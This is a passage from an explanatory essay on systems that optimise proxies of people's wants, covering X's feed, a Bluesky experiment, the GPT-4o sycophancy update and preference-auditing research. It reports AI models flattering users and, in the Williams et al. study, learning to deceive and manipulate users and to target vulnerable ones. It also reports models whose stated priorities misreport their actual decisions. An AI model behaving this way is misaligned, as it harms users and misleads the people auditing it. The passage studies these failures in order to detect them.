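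404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who said that the part of the algorithm that predicts replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds. He said that X had recently given predicted replies 15 times as much weight when the post came from a friend, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, but the change is a good example of correcting a proxy, because a reply to a friend is probably better evidence of interest than a reply to a stranger.

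### Randomly assigning people to feeds

A randomised experiment can show how a feed affects people over weeks. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes one led by the psychologist William Brady and published in *Nature* in 2026. The researchers used Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme users and frequent posters.

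The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that the increase in political posts after the election was 57.3%. The engagement feed also led people to believe their network was more hostile to the other political side.

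The third feed contained less toxic content than the engagement feed. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed. This is encouraging because companies often argue that people would be bored without engagement ranking.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that these differences came from the kinds of people using each feed. But the researchers built the engagement feed themselves, so the experiment doesn't directly measure what X's or Facebook's algorithm does. Bluesky's users lean left, and eight weeks is too short to reveal slow changes.

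The engagement feed didn't significantly change how people posted, liked or shared, but it did change their view of other people. A company that tracked only posts, likes and shares would have concluded that the feed had no effect on its users.

### The GPT-4o update

A chatbot can develop the same kind of problem when its developer trains it on users' ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

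OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update it examines added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

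OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose that a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9:

| Weight on thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

At a weight of 30%, the new signal narrows the gap but doesn't change which answer scores highest. The flattering answer scores highest once the weight passes about 43%. A developer who tested only lower weights could reasonably conclude that the thumbs data was harmless.

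Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the offline tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measures are close to the signal OpenAI had just added to training, so answers that got undeserved approval in training could get it again in the test. The booking assistant had a similar problem, because its test data, like its training data, contained only daytime flights.

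Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. They mostly described a change in tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company gave more weight to good metrics than to a few people's impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is people's impressions and the A/B tests look good. It planned to let volunteers try certain updates early and to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

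These are sensible changes, though a test for sycophancy only covers the omission that OpenAI has already discovered. The commitment to act on testers' impressions is more useful for finding the next omission. The cause of the sycophancy is also somewhat uncertain. OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and the account includes no test in which the model was retrained without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy went away.

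### When a system changes the choices it learns from

In the cases discussed so far, the user's wants have stayed the same and the system has measured them badly. A system in use also influences its own future data, because people can choose only from what it offers them.

Suppose 10% of the posts in a feed are angry, and a user is three times as likely to reply to an angry post as to any other. Each week, the software sets the share of angry posts equal to their share of last week's replies. In the second week, the share is 0.1 × 3 / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9), or 25%. Over the next three weeks, it rises to 50%, 75% and 90%. The user's habits haven't changed. The share rises because the software counts replies without allowing for how many angry posts it displayed.

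If the software instead compared replies per post displayed, the ratio would be three to one every week. Setting the shares in that ratio would keep angry posts at 75%. This would stop the runaway growth, but it wouldn't solve the original problem, which is that a reply may not mean approval.

Feeds can also change the people who use them. In an experiment on X that Nature Asia summarised in 2026, researchers assigned some users to the algorithmic feed and others to the chronological one. The algorithmic feed showed more posts by conservatives and activists. People assigned to it adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching people from the algorithmic feed back to the chronological one had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. So turning an algorithm off may not undo its influence, part of which can remain through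 the accounts that people still follow in the chronological feed.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model people whose reward functions can change over time and an AI whose actions can affect those changes. They show that standard methods, which assume that wants are fixed, can reward an AI for influencing people in ways they wouldn't choose.

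For example, suppose a reader could spend a year with either of two feeds:

| Feed | Daily score by the reader's wants today | Daily score by the reader's wants in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varied news | 5 | 5 |
| Mostly outrage | 2 | 9 |

If the outrage feed changes the reader's tastes at a steady rate, its average score over the year is 5.5. A system that scores each day by that day's wants therefore picks outrage, while one that uses only the reader's current wants picks varied news. The second choice seems better, but if the scores were the same for learning the violin, the second system would also keep away someone who would find the early practice unpleasant and later love it.

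Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when preferences can change. Each one either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or was too cautious. Shortening how far ahead the system plans can help, because a system that plans only one day ahead gains nothing from changing the reader's tastes over a year. But this doesn't remove the problem, since the feed in the earlier example drifted towards anger without any planning.

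In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models to get good ratings from simulated users, in settings that included booking help and therapy-style conversations. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else.

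This makes the problem hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, a tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Continued safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that good behaviour towards most users is weak evidence of good behaviour towards all of them. Because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real products.

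### Inferring an assistant's own preferences

Methods that infer what people want from their choices can also help audit an AI system. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave language models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood problems. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

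If p is the estimated probability, the expected costs of the three choices are:

- diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- rule out: p × cost of a missed case
- defer: cost of deferring

Suppose a model never defers, and switches from ruling the condition out to diagnosing it when p reaches 20%. At that point, 0.8 times the cost of a false alarm equals 0.2 times the cost of a missed case, so the model is acting as though a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Real decisions don't switch so cleanly at one threshold, so Yamin and colleagues fitted the costs with the same softmax formula that economists use to model people's choices.

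They also asked each model what costs it would use. They then measured how often each set of costs, combined with the model's own probabilities, predicted its actual decision:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

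The fitted costs have an unfair advantage because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions they were used to predict. In some tests, the models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to predict by setting the cost of deferring close to zero. Still, the reported costs predicted the decisions badly. A hospital that asked one of these models how it weighs missed cases against false alarms could get a seriously misleading answer.

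Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough, and sometimes it moved them in the wrong direction. Including a probability in the prompt made the models act as though deferring cost more. The inferred costs therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, so an auditor should use the same prompt as the finished product.

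Other preferences show up when a model can choose its own work. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 language models pairs of tasks or questions and had them do whichever one they picked. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. The average effect was −310 Elo points, which means a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy". A test that only checks whether a model's answers are honest would miss it, because the model avoids answering these questions. Most chatbots can't choose their questions, but an agent that decides which parts of a job to do first has more room to act on such a preference.

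When an assistant chooses for someone, its decisions may reflect both the user's wants and its own tendencies. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, proposes a way to separate the two. It uses the Luce rule, which is the Boltzmann formula written with positive scores: the probability of choosing an option is its score divided by the total score of the menu. The probability that the assistant chooses option x is then

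α × u(x) / (sum of u over the menu) + (1 − α) × v(x) / (sum of v over the menu),

where u is the user's score, v is the assistant's own score, and α is how often the assistant follows the user. Suleymanov calls α compliance, and calls the similarity of u and v alignment.

For example, suppose a booking assistant follows the user 80% of the time. The user scores a cheap flight 6, a direct flight 3 and a flight with a certain airline 1. The assistant's own scores are 1, 1 and 8, perhaps because its training data favoured that airline:

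| Menu | Chooser | Cheap | Direct | Airline | Cheap ÷ direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two flights | User | 66.7% | 33.3% | – | 2.00 |
| Two flights | Assistant | 63.3% | 36.7% | – | 1.73 |
| Three flights | User | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.00 |
| Three flights | Assistant | 50% | 26% | 24% | 1.92 |

Under the Luce rule, adding a third flight never changes the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the other two. The user's ratio stays at 2, but the assistant's moves from 1.73 to 1.92. Suleymanov proves that, in this model, some ratio must change whenever the assistant partly follows the user and partly follows different preferences of its own.

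If the auditor also has the user's choices, they can work out α. They subtract the user's share from the assistant's choices and check whether what remains follows the Luce rule. With α = 0.8, the remaining ratio of cheap to direct flights is 1 on both menus, which fits the rule because the ratio stays the same. With α = 0.5, it is 1.5 on one menu and about 1.8 on the other, so 0.5 must be wrong.

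An auditor who sees only the assistant's choices can usually recover both the user's scores and the assistant's own if there are at least four options, but can't tell which set is whose. An assistant that follows the user's scores 80% of the time produces the same data as one that follows its own 80% of the time, with the two sets swapped. The auditor could assume that the assistant mostly follows the user, but that is one of the things an audit should check.

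Separating alignment from compliance is useful because a perfectly compliant assistant makes the same choices whether or not its own preferences match the user's. If compliance falls from 100% to 80%, an assistant that shares the user's preferences still makes the same choices, but the assistant in the example books its favoured airline 24% of the time instead of 10%.

The calculation assumes that the user and the assistant each have a single set of scores, which could be false for either of them. Erna, the dinner guest who takes an apple only when there is other fruit, breaks the Luce rule even with no assistant involved. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a mixture of several rankings often predicts a language model's choices better than one ranking does. An auditor who allows for only two sets of scores could mistake one of the model's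 own rankings for the user's.

An auditor can estimate how much weight a model gives a factor only if that factor varies between the options, as is also true when learning preferences from people. The medical tests show how a model weighs missed cases against false alarms, but not whether it would protect a patient's privacy. To find such an omission, an auditor has to either think of it and test for it, or notice it while watching the system in use.

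### Warning signs

- People use the product more but don't prefer what it gives them when someone asks, as with the political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed.
- A rare or ambiguous action has a large weight in the score, as replies did on X.
- The test before release relies on the same kind of approval as the training did, and experienced testers are uneasy despite good results. Both happened with GPT-4o.
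- Average ratings are good, but nobody has looked separately at the people who are easiest to mislead. In the experiment with simulated users, these were only 2% of the total.
- Users' habits or opinions move towards what the system promotes and don't move back when it is switched off, as in the experiment on X.
- The system's description of its own priorities doesn't predict its decisions, as with the medical diagnoses.
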